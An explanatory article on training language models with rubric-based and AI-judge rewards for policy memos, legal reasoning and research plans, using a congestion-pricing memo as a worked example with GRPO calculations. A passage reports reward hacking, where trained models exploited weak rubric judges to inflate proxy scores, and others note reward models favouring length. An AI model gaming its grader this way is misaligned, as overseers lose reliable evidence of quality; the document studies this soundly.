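# Rubrics and AI judges as training rewards for policy analysis, legal reasoning and argument

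## Why a policy memo has no automatic check, and what could replace one

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A person or a program can do the scoring, but the method has worked best where a program can. If the task is to write code that sorts a list of addresses, for example, a computer can run tests that someone has already written and show within a second or so whether the code passes. No such tests exist for a policy memo, a short document that analyses a public decision and recommends an option to whoever has to decide. If a memo advises a city to charge drivers for entering its centre, a transport economist could read it and form an opinion, or the city could take the advice and see what happens, but neither would give the quick, automatic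 result that tests give.

Developers still want models to write good policy memos, legal opinions and arguments. None of these has an automatic check, so developers have looked for a substitute that can produce a score. How good the substitute has to be depends on how training uses the score.

### How a score trains a model

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version of the method, the trained model (the language model whose outputs are scored) writes several answers to a prompt. Each answer gets a numerical score, the reward. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly so that answers scoring above the group's average become more probable and those below it less probable, then repeats this with new prompts. In technical papers, "the policy" means the trained model itself, not government policy. The term comes from older work in which a policy was an agent's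 rule for choosing its actions.

The model can learn without being shown a good answer, as long as some of its attempts are better than others and the scores reflect which. But this takes many scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical prompts and sampled 16 answers to each, so a single pass through the set required scoring about 320,000 answers.

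A program computes a verifiable reward by checking the answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games, which end in a win or a loss. In all of these, somebody wrote down the right answer, or a procedure for recognising it, before training began.

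Many tasks are far easier to check than to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to confirm, and that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Training exploits this gap. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says that to practise a task, a model must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and have them rewarded automatically. Mathematics and code meet these conditions at very little expense, so a model can fail thousands of times in an afternoon and learn from the failures.

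A check's accuracy matters as much as its speed, because training reinforces whatever the check rewards, including wrong answers. A deterministic check has no learned scoring model whose errors the trained model could exploit, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts as the main advantage of verifiable rewards. But if the tests are weak, a program can pass them and still be wrong.

### What anyone can check in a memo

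The quality of a policy memo has four parts, and they differ in who can check them and when.

Cited facts and arithmetic are the easy part, since a checker can deal with them on the day the memo arrives. New York City began charging vehicles to enter its central business district in January 2025, the first American city to do so, and a memo recommending the same elsewhere would probably borrow its numbers. The peak toll for a car is $9; anyone can look that up. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, estimated that a driver going into the district every weekday saves 12.5 hours a year, and anyone can redo that sum too: 8% of a 36-minute trip, over roughly 260 weekdays. (Strictly, an 8% rise in speed takes about 7.4% off the travel time, which would make it more like 11.6 hours. A calculator finds this only if somebody has thought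 to set up the right sum.)

Judging a memo's reasoning and coverage takes an expert. For example, studies disagree about how New York's congestion toll affected air quality. *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026) describes a Cornell study that found significantly cleaner air in Lower Manhattan after the toll began, a Columbia study that found more pollution in the South Bronx, and a report by the city's health department that found neither. Three memos could each cite a different one of these studies accurately and recommend three different things, and a fact-checking program would pass them all. An expert has to decide whether each memo should have mentioned the other two studies, whether its conclusion follows, and whether it leaves out the traffic that diverts around the zone. This review takes the expert's time, and another expert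 may disagree with the result.

The policy's effects come much later, after the city has adopted the charge, and someone then has to estimate what would have happened without it. Cook and colleagues report that average peak speeds in New York's charging zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour, or about 18%. Speeds also rose over the same months in most cities without a toll, and the gain was 15% when measured against a composite of five other cities. That correction is modest, but early analyses with less data occasionally gave conflicting results even on whether journeys had become faster or slower.

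The toll's effect on air pollution is even harder to measure. In *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026), the New York City Health Department explains that a simple before-and-after comparison could not isolate it. The department waited for a full year of data, used as a control an expressway where it expected the toll to change nothing, and included temperature, wind and rain in its model. It still found no significant difference in the zone. One reason is that traffic produces only about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions, so cutting traffic by a tenth would remove about 1.4% of them, which is hard to detect amid pollution from wildfires, heating and restaurant kitchens.

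The verdict on a memo can also depend on when it is checked. London introduced its congestion charge in February 2003, and after the first full year Transport for London's *TfL Publish C-Charge Annual Report* reported that congestion in the zone had fallen 30%. Transport for London's *Congestion charging five years on* reported that congestion had returned to its old level, even though 21% less traffic was entering the original zone. Utility companies had been digging up the streets to replace water and gas mains, and the city had given road space to pedestrians. The agency maintained that congestion would have been significantly worse without the charge, which is plausible, but nobody could observe London without the charge to check. A 2002 memo that predicted a lasting fall in congestion would have looked right in 2004 and wrong in 2008 because of roadworks.

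Last, writing a memo involves weighing values, and measurement cannot settle how to weigh them, even in principle. Critics of New York's toll argued that it would burden people on low incomes. Cook and colleagues found that trips into the zone sped up by 8 to 9% from neighbourhoods at every income level. This is relevant but does not settle the matter, because the $9 toll is a larger share of a smaller wage. They also found that residents of the Bronx reached the zone faster while average speeds on the Bronx's own roads fell by 2.5%. These figures do not determine how much slower driving in the Bronx is worth accepting for a quicker trip to Manhattan. A poll could record what people want, but not whether a memo had treated their interests fairly, and opinions can change. In Stockholm, according to the same paper, 36% of residents favoured a congestion charge before its launch and 66% a year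 later.

The New York City Health Department moves readily from measurement to values. After finding no significant effect on the air, it concludes that reduced congestion, better transit and spending on mitigation clearly show the programme's overall benefit. That may be right, but it depends on how much weight each effect is given, and those weights did not come from the air measurements.

### Why training cannot wait for results

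The delay before outcomes are known is enough to rule them out as the reward, even for the part of a memo that predicts effects. Each adjustment of the model requires scores for answers that the current model, or one close to it, has just written, so if every score took a year, a hundred adjustments would take a hundred years.

Even if a policy's results came in overnight, GRPO would lack outcomes to compare. It learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, and a city can follow at most one of sixteen conflicting recommendations, so the other fifteen memos have no outcome. Most real advice also has no outcome, or has one only after a very long time. Mayor John Lindsay proposed tolls on New York's East River crossings in the early 1970s and withdrew the plan. Michael Bloomberg's 2007 proposal stalled in the state assembly, and the charge that finally began in 2025 had been in the state budget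 since 2019.

One could test the model on old cases, for example by asking it for the memo that London needed in 2002 on charging drivers to enter its centre, and scoring the memo against what followed. This might be useful as an occasional test. As a training signal, it would be limited by a shortage of cases, because few cities have charged for entry to their centres, and the model has probably already read how those cases turned out. It would also reward luck, because a policy can turn out well or badly however careful the memo was.

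### Three substitutes

What remains is judgement, which developers have to turn into numbers quickly enough to feed the training procedure.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one task, for grading an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to educational measurement. It argues that rubrics became more important in AI after verifiable rewards succeeded in mathematics and code but left open-ended tasks behind. For the congestion-charge memo, an expert might ask for an estimate of traffic on the roads just outside the zone. This is a presence criterion, which the memo meets by including something. The expert might also require that the memo not present a before-and-after change as the effect of the toll. This is an absence criterion, which the memo meets by avoiding a fault. A grader decides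 yes or no on each criterion, and the reward is roughly the weighted share that the memo meets. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is then a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

Comparing memos requires less explanation from experts. An expert reads two memos on the same question and records which is better. This record is called a pairwise preference. People who would struggle to list what makes a memo good can often still pick the better of two. Since no expert can read hundreds of thousands of answers, developers collect preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any new answer a single score. The score comes without reasons, and Chen and colleagues describe the rise of rubrics as partly a reaction to this. Gunjal and colleagues object that reward models need many comparisons and tend to rely on superficial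 features such as length and formatting.

The third substitute is grading by another language model, called a judge here and a "verifier", "grader" or "autograder" in some papers. In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns a mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues trained one version of their model on such marks from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave the same judge a rubric in other runs. The substitutes therefore overlap in practice. An expert may write the criteria, but a judge nearly always applies them because there are too many answers for people to grade. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls these rewards "semi-verifiable". The criteria are explicit, but a fallible model decides whether the answer satisfies them.

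All of these produce a proxy reward, which is the score that training optimises in place of the quality it stands for. A test suite is also a proxy, but usually a much closer one. Anyone who wants to train a memo-writing model on a proxy reward has three questions to answer about it.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether their judges' scores matched expert opinion by using pairs of medical answers, one that practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest improved most. This is encouraging, but spotting a damaged answer is probably easier than ranking two competent memos, and medical questions have settled answers more often than questions about tolls do.

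An AI judge's scores can match experts' on ordinary answers but not on the unusual ones a model learns to write during training to score well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific prompts with weak judges and saw large gains in the proxy reward that a panel of three stronger judges did not confirm. The exploitation grew as training went on. One recurring error was giving credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. That error does not seem specific to medicine, though its size in policy work could well differ.

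Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* gives a similar caution about AI judges. It checks its training judges against a stronger one, but notes that agreement with the stronger judge does not establish correctness. Before New York's toll began, 90% of the economists in a survey that Cook and colleagues cite expected it to reduce congestion substantially inside the zone, while most were unsure about the roads just outside. Early results support the prediction for the zone, and speeds on the surrounding roads mostly rose as well, but neither finding could have been used in a reward before the toll began.

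## How a rubric turns expert judgement into a reward

Suppose a city wants a memo advising it whether to charge drivers for entering its centre, and a transport economist is helping to train a model to write it. She has to write down what she looks for in such a memo before the model writes any drafts, and precisely enough for an AI judge to apply her criteria without her.

### Writing the criteria

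She wants the memo to make a clear recommendation, give a sourced estimate of the charge's effect on traffic and revenue, compare three options, and identify who would lose. These are presence criteria. Her one absence criterion is that the memo should not make unsupported causal claims.

A criterion's wording matters because the judge has little else to go on. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, a set of legal and financial test questions with rubrics. They asked the professionals who wrote the rubrics to make each criterion test one thing only, contain all the information the grader needs, and be clear enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. "Identifies who would lose" is therefore weaker than a criterion that lists the losers, such as low-paid drivers with no train to take, or residents just outside the boundary who get the diverted traffic.

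The economist's criterion, "a sourced estimate of traffic and revenue", breaks these rules because it contains several demands. A memo could source its traffic figure and invent the revenue, so she should split the criterion. Professionals make the same mistake. In a sample task that Akyürek and colleagues print, about a bank running short of liquid assets, one criterion worth the maximum 10 points requires all four steps of a response plan. A judge applying it strictly would award none of those points to an answer with three of the steps.

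*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives a reason for keeping criteria small and objective. Mistakenly rewarding a bad answer often harms training more than failing to reward a good one, and a judge makes fewer mistakes when it has less to check at once.

The economist also writes her rubric specifically for this memo. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written rubrics for a specific question separated good answers from bad ones more accurately than coarser rubrics did. A criterion like "The memo is well argued" would fit any subject, but the judge would have to work out what a good argument about road pricing looks like, which is the knowledge the economist was supposed to supply.

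### Setting the weights

Akyürek and colleagues had their experts choose each criterion's level of importance, then a number within that level's range. A criterion gets 8 to 10 if an answer that misses it has failed, 4 to 7 if it materially improves the answer, and 1 to 3 if it is a welcome extra. Faults get negative numbers in the same ranges.

The economist gives 4 to the estimate, 3 each to the recommendation, the comparison and the losers, and −5 to the unsupported causal claim. Most of her criteria would count as extras on the PRBench scale, but within one rubric only the ratios between weights matter, because the formula divides by the total. She sets the weights by how much she minds each failure, since her knowledge of tolls doesn't determine them.

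### From yes and no to a number

The judge now reads a draft and answers yes or no to each criterion. The reward adds the weights of the positive criteria that the draft meets to the weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, then divides by everything on offer, ignoring minus signs:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of the absolute weights of all criteria)

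For the economist's rubric the denominator is 3 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 18. Suppose the model writes four drafts.

| Does the memo… | Weight | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Draft D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| make a clear recommendation? | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| give a sourced estimate of traffic and revenue? | 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| compare three options? | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| identify who would lose? | 3 | yes | no | no | yes |
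| make an unsupported causal claim? | −5 | yes | no | no | no |
| **Reward** | | 13/18 | 15/18 | 11/18 | 18/18 |

Draft A includes everything the economist asked for, but it also makes the unsupported claim and so misses out on 5 points. As a result, it scores below Draft B, even though B never mentions the losers.

When a rubric has only one verifiable criterion, its weight cancels out of the formula. If the criterion is that the answer equals 42, with weight w, an answer of 42 earns w ÷ w = 1 and any other answer earns 0 ÷ w = 0. The only possible dispute is whether 42 is correct. With two or more criteria, the reward also depends on the weights, and therefore on the judgement of whoever chose them.

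A negative weight can penalise an answer for avoiding a mistake. In an example from the science data of Gunjal and colleagues, a criterion with a weight of −1 is that an answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility constants. Read literally, this criterion would take a point from an answer that met it. The researchers avoided this problem in their weighted-sum runs by ignoring the generated weights and giving each category of criterion a fixed value, with 0.9 for avoiding a fault.

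### From rewards to an update

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how far the draft stands above or below the others in its group:

advantage = (draft's reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

The four drafts have a mean reward of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Their advantages are about −0.48 for A, 0.29 for B, −1.26 for C and 1.45 for D. Training makes D much more probable, B slightly more probable, and A and C less probable. A cap limits how far one update can move the model, and the standard version also penalises moving too far from a reference copy.

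Older methods train another model to predict how well an answer should score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves the memory this would take by comparing each answer with the group's mean score instead, so developers often sample more answers per prompt. But a draft's advantage then depends on which other drafts are in the group. Draft B ignores the people the charge would hurt, and training still reinforces it because C is worse. If C had scored as high as D, the mean would have been 16/18 and B would have fallen below it.

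The update also applies the same advantage to every word of a draft, as Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Draft A's well-sourced traffic estimate therefore becomes less probable along with its bad causal claim. Over many groups this should mostly even out, because sourced estimates will turn up more often in high-scoring drafts than in low-scoring ones.

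The weights can determine whether training makes a draft more or less likely. If the economist had given 6 points to identifying the losers instead of 3, A would have scored 16/21 and B 15/21, with a mean of 15.75/21 across the four drafts, so A's advantage would be positive and B's negative. Both signs are reversed from the original weighting, and the choice between the weightings rests partly on a value judgement about whether ignoring the losers is worse than making an unsupported claim.

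Changing how the formula treats penalties can leave the advantages unchanged. The main PRBench score subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides by the positive weights alone, which would give A 8/13 and B 10/13. For any one rubric, this only shifts and stretches the scale. GRPO undoes both changes when it subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the standard deviation, so the four advantages are exactly the same. The choice does matter when a benchmark averages scores over many tasks, or in GRPO variants that skip the division by the standard deviation.

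A pass mark would have been much less useful than a graded score. If only a faultless memo earned a reward, D would get an advantage of 1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, so the model would not learn that B is better than C. Without D in the group, all the rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Bansal and colleagues calculate that if a model succeeds one time in ten and writes eight answers, 43% of groups contain no success. Training therefore tends to stall on the prompts where the model most needs to improve.

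The researchers tested a remedy on a small model that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed these explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked that a judge using the criteria ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts did. Scores varied within only 6.5% of groups under a pass/fail reward, compared with about 44% when the reward combined the expert criteria with a graded measure of search success.

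Spread in the scores was not enough by itself; the differences also had to track what experts care about. Without the expert criteria, the graded search measure produced almost as much spread (41%), but the trained model found the right document in its top three results 71.9% of the time, no better than leaving the query unchanged. Adding the expert criteria raised this to 74%, a modest gain on a task whose output is one line long.

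### Rubrics as Rewards

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues published the experiment that did most to establish the method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using their medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models, rather than experts, wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric gives heavy weight to using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and less weight to showing the calculation and explaining why the doctor should not correct the whole deficit at once.

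The researchers compared two ways of turning a rubric into a single mark. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and the weighted formula combines the results, as with the economist's drafts. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole rubric and returns one mark from 1 to 10. The baselines included the plain mark with no rubric, a mark given after comparing the answer with a reference answer, and a version that used the same generic criteria for every prompt.

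Implicit aggregation did best overall. In relative terms, it beat the plain mark by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. The generic criteria did worse than the question-specific ones. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the gain may reflect its biases. The GPQA gain is smaller but stronger evidence, because the exam has an answer key.

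Another comparison, on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, helps show where the improvement came from. Training on a plain mark gave a score of 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised it to 31.7%, and using a rubric generated without a reference answer instead raised it to 32.0%. A rubric generated from a reference answer reached 35.9%. The rubric and the reference answer each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12.

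The weights had surprisingly little effect. Removing the importance labels changed the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, if anything a slight improvement. This may be because good medical answers tend to meet the most important criteria together, so reweighting the criteria rarely changes which answer wins. Policy drafts can do better on one criterion by doing worse on another, as A and B do, so this result might not apply to them.

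With implicit aggregation, the judge does not have to show how it balances the criteria, a drawback that matters more for policy than for medicine. With explicit weights, a city official who disagrees with the economist can see that "identifies who would lose" has a weight of 3 and ask for a 6. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights are easier to interpret and control but harder to tune.

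### What expert rubrics cost

Two benchmarks show how much work it takes for professionals to write rubrics themselves. Both are for testing models rather than training them, but writing a training rubric to the same standard would take similar work.

PRBench is closer to policy work. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals. Those working on legal questions had law degrees, and those working on financial ones had a master's degree, a chartered analyst's qualification or at least six years' experience. The professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per task. Many tasks involve helping someone make a decision, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check looked for badly formed criteria.

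At the end, experts who had not written the tasks marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreed with 93.9% of them. This is good evidence that the individual criteria are sound, but weaker evidence about whole rubrics, because the reviewers judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed. A reviewer who thought the congestion-charge rubric badly needed a criterion on air quality could still have agreed with all five existing criteria.

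*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) is smaller in scale but goes into more depth. Its 38 annotators, most with doctorates or business degrees, produced 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, each requiring a report of several pages. One finance task is to write an investment memo on a scheme that sells bonds to pay for vaccines, and on whether other global health causes could copy it. This is close to a policy memo. One criterion is that the memo states that a breach of the scheme's liquidity policy could damage its credit rating.

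Experts often know what they want from an answer but describe it badly the first time. The annotators were not allowed to use language models at any stage, and each task took them 10 to 20 hours to devise the question, write 15 to 60 criteria and grade three models' answers. Even so, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some point.

Experts applied the finished criteria very consistently. When two more specialists regraded 1,127 answer-criterion pairs, agreement reached a kappa of 0.912, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In PRBench, two experts grading the same answers reached a kappa of only 0.589. The tasks and graders differed, so the gap could have several causes, but evidently two professionals may grade differently even when the criteria are required to be objective.

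Applying a rubric is cheap. Wang and colleagues report that running their benchmark with o3, an OpenAI model, costs about $12. Writing the rubrics is expensive because each task takes 10 to 20 hours, so 80 tasks take 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting the reviewers' time. A training set of 20,000 prompts, the size that Gunjal and colleagues used in medicine, would need 200,000 to 400,000 hours, or 100 to 200 years of one person's full-time work. A developer could save time by using fewer prompts or shorter rubrics, but probably not enough to have experts write every rubric.

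### Rubrics written by machines

Most training rubrics therefore come from language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, generated about 110,000 of them in three stages. First, a model writes criteria after reading the question, a sample answer and a list of principles for good rubrics. The researchers include the sample answer because criteria written from the question alone tend to be generic. Next, they pool criteria from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and merge the duplicates. Finally, a model compares two strong answers and adds criteria for what makes an excellent answer exceptional. For the congestion-charge memo, this stage might turn "compares three options" into "compares three options by their effect on the same groups over the same period".

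Li and colleagues tested their rubrics on the medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used, replacing the original rubrics. Training a 14-billion-parameter model on the new rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. In a separate comparison, rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in one go led to a score of 60.9, and the full three-stage process led to 66.2. A large part of the improvement may therefore come from newer models writing better criteria, rather than from the process.

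Li and colleagues also dropped negative criteria because the judge often misgraded them and the trained model scored higher without them (66.2 against 63.2). But without negative criteria, the economist's drafts A and D would tie.

Their best model scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. On GPQA-Diamond, which is graded against an answer key, it scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. Rubric training can evidently make a small model very good at writing answers that meet physicians' criteria without giving it a large model's knowledge.

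Gunjal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of human and machine rubrics by training the same model with each. The model scored 34.8% on HealthBench with physician-written rubrics and 35.9% with machine-written ones. The difference is too small to show that the machine-written rubrics are better, but they worked about as well even though physicians had also written the test's criteria.

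However, those machine rubrics were derived from reference answers, and without them the score fell to 32.0%. In effect, part of the expert's work had moved from the rubric to the reference answer. Medical questions often come with an answer that doctors accept, but a question about whether to charge drivers has no such answer unless an expert first writes a model memo. A rubric derived from that memo would tend to favour the expert's recommendation as well as her reasoning. For policy work, the 32.0% figure is probably the better guide, and it is still well above the 23.9% from a plain mark. RubricHub does not settle the matter either, because its prompts cover medicine, science, instruction-following, writing and chat, with no category for law or public policy.

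### Research plans as a close case

A research plan, like a policy memo, recommends a course of action, has many acceptable versions, and is slow and expensive to test. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans in machine learning, medicine and across the quantitative sciences.

The rubrics came from published papers. For each paper, one model described the problem the scientists faced and listed 15 features a good plan would need, and a second model kept the best 10. The machine-learning training set had 6,872 of these problems. In one of them, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its criteria repeat demands in the stated goal, such as full automation, while others cover things the goal leaves out, such as a rule for when to stop revising.

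The judge was a frozen copy of the model from before training. It was given the rubric and a reference solution, which the model being trained did not have, so grading a plan was easier than writing one. For each criterion, the judge also listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke, such as being specific or avoiding needless cost. A criterion counted as met only if that list was empty. The reward was the share of equally weighted criteria met, minus a penalty for plans over 750 words, which was added because early versions had grown much longer during training. GRPO compared eight plans at a time.

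In trials, a smaller model improved most when its training used both the specific criteria and the general guidelines. According to a stronger judge, it met 12% of criteria before training and 29.7% after training with both. It reached 20.9% without the specific criteria and 19.8% without the guidelines. Training it to imitate reference solutions instead cut the figure to 3.4%. The model copied their style, even their opening word, but began to miss explicit requirements.

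Goel and colleagues then paid for a large expert evaluation, which is rare in this literature. Twenty-five machine-learning specialists compared plans from the main 30-billion-parameter model before and after training, on 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted per judgement, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and by 31 to 2 where all three agreed. The average mark rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, a smaller change than one might expect from the win rate. The experts also rated 84% of the extracted criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

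This is the best evidence so far that rubric rewards can improve open-ended professional writing as judged by people who did not write the rubrics, but it has limits. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were forecasting when they judged, 73% of the time, that the trained model's plan would lead to better results. For medicine and the other sciences, the evidence comes from a panel of AI judges, which agreed only weakly with the experts on machine learning plans (a kappa of about 0.3). A rubric taken from a published paper also contains some knowledge of what worked, because papers usually report what happened when someone tried the idea, whereas a policy memo is normally finished before anyone has tried what it proposes.

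The experts also found that training had made the plans worse in some ways. They preferred the trained model's plan only 44% of the time on how clear it was to execute, and 36% on feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps. The guidelines had covered cost and effort, but the judge applied them badly. It graded the plans as increasingly efficient, while a stronger model graded them as less and less so. A city would have the same problem if a congestion-charge memo met all five of the economist's criteria but recommended a scheme too complicated to run.

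## Expert comparisons of two answers as a reward

An economist who forgot to include complexity in her rubric could still notice it when comparing two memos. Suppose both are about charging drivers, and one recommends forty rates that depend on the vehicle, the hour and the street. She will probably prefer the other. To penalize the complexity with her rubric, she would have had to foresee the problem before either memo was written.

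An expert comparing two answers also doesn't have to choose weights or decide what a 7 out of 10 means. Two economists might give the same memo a 6 and an 8 because one marks more harshly, and still agree that it is better than another memo.

But if she reports only that Draft B beat Draft A, the developer can't tell whether she preferred B for its traffic estimate or its neat headings, or which of its weaknesses she tolerated. The developer also can't tell whether B is ready to send to the mayor, or whether both memos are useless and B is just less bad.

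### Turning choices into scores

GRPO needs a number for every draft, and a comparison gives only a winner. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, s, and that the chance of an expert preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_a − s_b)))

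Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that is 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is 2 points ahead wins 88%. The formula also works backwards, from a win rate to a gap:

s_a − s_b = ln(P / (1 − P))

For example, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) found in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* that professors preferred a language model's answer to a colleague's in an average of 75.33% of comparisons. This puts the models' answers about 1.12 points ahead on this scale, since ln(0.7533 ÷ 0.2467) is about 1.12.

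Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of 3 does not show that a memo is good. This doesn't matter in GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score anyway, but a city can't decide from the score whether a memo is good enough to use.

The model also assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If A beats B 75.33% of the time and B beats C equally often, the gaps add up to 2.23, and A should beat C 90% of the time. Experts' actual choices may not follow this pattern. A gap of 1.12 could mean that every expert would pick A about three times out of four, or that three-quarters of experts always pick A and the rest never do. The formula gives the same gap in both cases, though they are very different situations for a memo about tolls.

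To score a fixed set of answers, a program searches for the scores that make the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible. But a model in training keeps writing new drafts that nobody has compared. A reward model therefore replaces the list of scores with a neural network, usually an adapted language model, that reads a prompt and an answer and produces s. For each recorded choice, its training tries to reduce this quantity:

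loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose the economist preferred Draft B, but the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.2. The formula gives B a 43% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.85. Training adjusts the network to raise B's score and lower A's, in proportion to the 57% chance it gave A. Once B's score is one point higher than A's, B's predicted chance is 73%, the loss is 0.31, and the adjustment from this pair is smaller.

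After training on many such pairs, the network can score drafts that no expert has read, and GRPO can use those scores as it would a rubric's. The network learns whatever predicts the experts' choices, so it can come to reward length if the experts tend to choose longer answers.

### Law professors choose between short answers

Salinas and colleagues recruited sixteen contract law professors from fourteen American law schools, all using the same casebook. The professors submitted questions like those students ask in office hours, and the researchers picked 40. Ten were about particular cases or statutes, ten about legal doctrine, ten about hypothetical situations, and ten about the policy behind a rule. In one hypothetical, a seller will accept an answer only in sky-writing, and the buyer sends a telegram. One policy question is why contract law disfavours punitive damages.

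Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could look things up in the casebook. The researchers told both systems to aim for about 90 words, based on the length of the professors' sample answers. In August 2025, the professors compared pairs of anonymous answers, none of them their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 choices and could not declare a tie. In trial runs, each choice took about 45 seconds.

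All sixteen professors preferred the models' answers overall, each at least 56% of the time. The models did about equally well on every kind of question, including policy. Results varied much more by which professor wrote the competing answer, with individual professors' win rates against the models ranging from 3% to 51%. When these results are converted to scores, the best and worst professors are about 3.5 points apart, roughly three times the gap between the models and the average professor.

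The professors could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. A comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good, and the flags partly make up for this because an answer can win its comparison and still be flagged. The professors flagged 3.53% of the models' answers and 12.06% of their colleagues', although the rate for individual colleagues ranged from 1% to nearly 40%.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard rather than sixteen private tastes. As evidence, they show that professors who saw the same pair agreed more often than a minimum implied by Gemini's win rate. This is weak evidence, because agreement can't fall below that minimum as they define it, even if the professors choose at random. A fairer benchmark is 63%, the rate at which two judges would agree if each independently picked Gemini 75.92% of the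 time, its win rate against professors. The professors agreed about 65% of the time on doctrine and on invented situations, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Agreement was well above the benchmark only on policy, which is encouraging for policy memos, but there were only ten policy questions.

How the professors judged one another's answers is better evidence that they shared a standard. They were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over a model's when the other judges also rated the colleague's answer highly. This was much the same whether the professors' own answers were strong or weak.

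The results fit less well with the assumption that quality can be measured on a single scale. Gemini beat professors 75.92% of the time, and NotebookLM beat them 74.75% of the time. On a single scale, those rates would give NotebookLM about a 48% chance of beating Gemini, but it won 40.36% of their direct comparisons. Some of the difference could be chance, but professors may also use different criteria to compare two polished answers than they do when a busy colleague wrote one of the answers in three minutes.

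To test whether the models were winning on style, the researchers measured seven features of each answer, including its length, readability, references to legal authority and use of questions to guide the student. Only length clearly correlated with winning, even though the models were told to stay within the professors' usual range of lengths. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise similar rival had nearly double the odds of winning, which means it would win about 65% of the time. Readability and teaching devices correlated with losing.

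The models still won more often than these features predicted, and Salinas and colleagues conclude that content explains at least part of the models' lead. That is plausible, but style could also explain the wins that the features didn't predict. The features are based on counts of words and punctuation, which cannot capture everything that makes an answer sound authoritative.

The researchers also wanted to rank models that the professors had never seen, so they tested Meta's Llama-4 Maverick as a judge. For each professor, they took the pairs that the professor had judged and found which answer the majority of the other professors preferred. Maverick agreed with that majority about as often as the professor who agreed with it most. They then had Maverick judge 42,652 comparisons among eleven AI systems. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, and every system came out above the professors on average.

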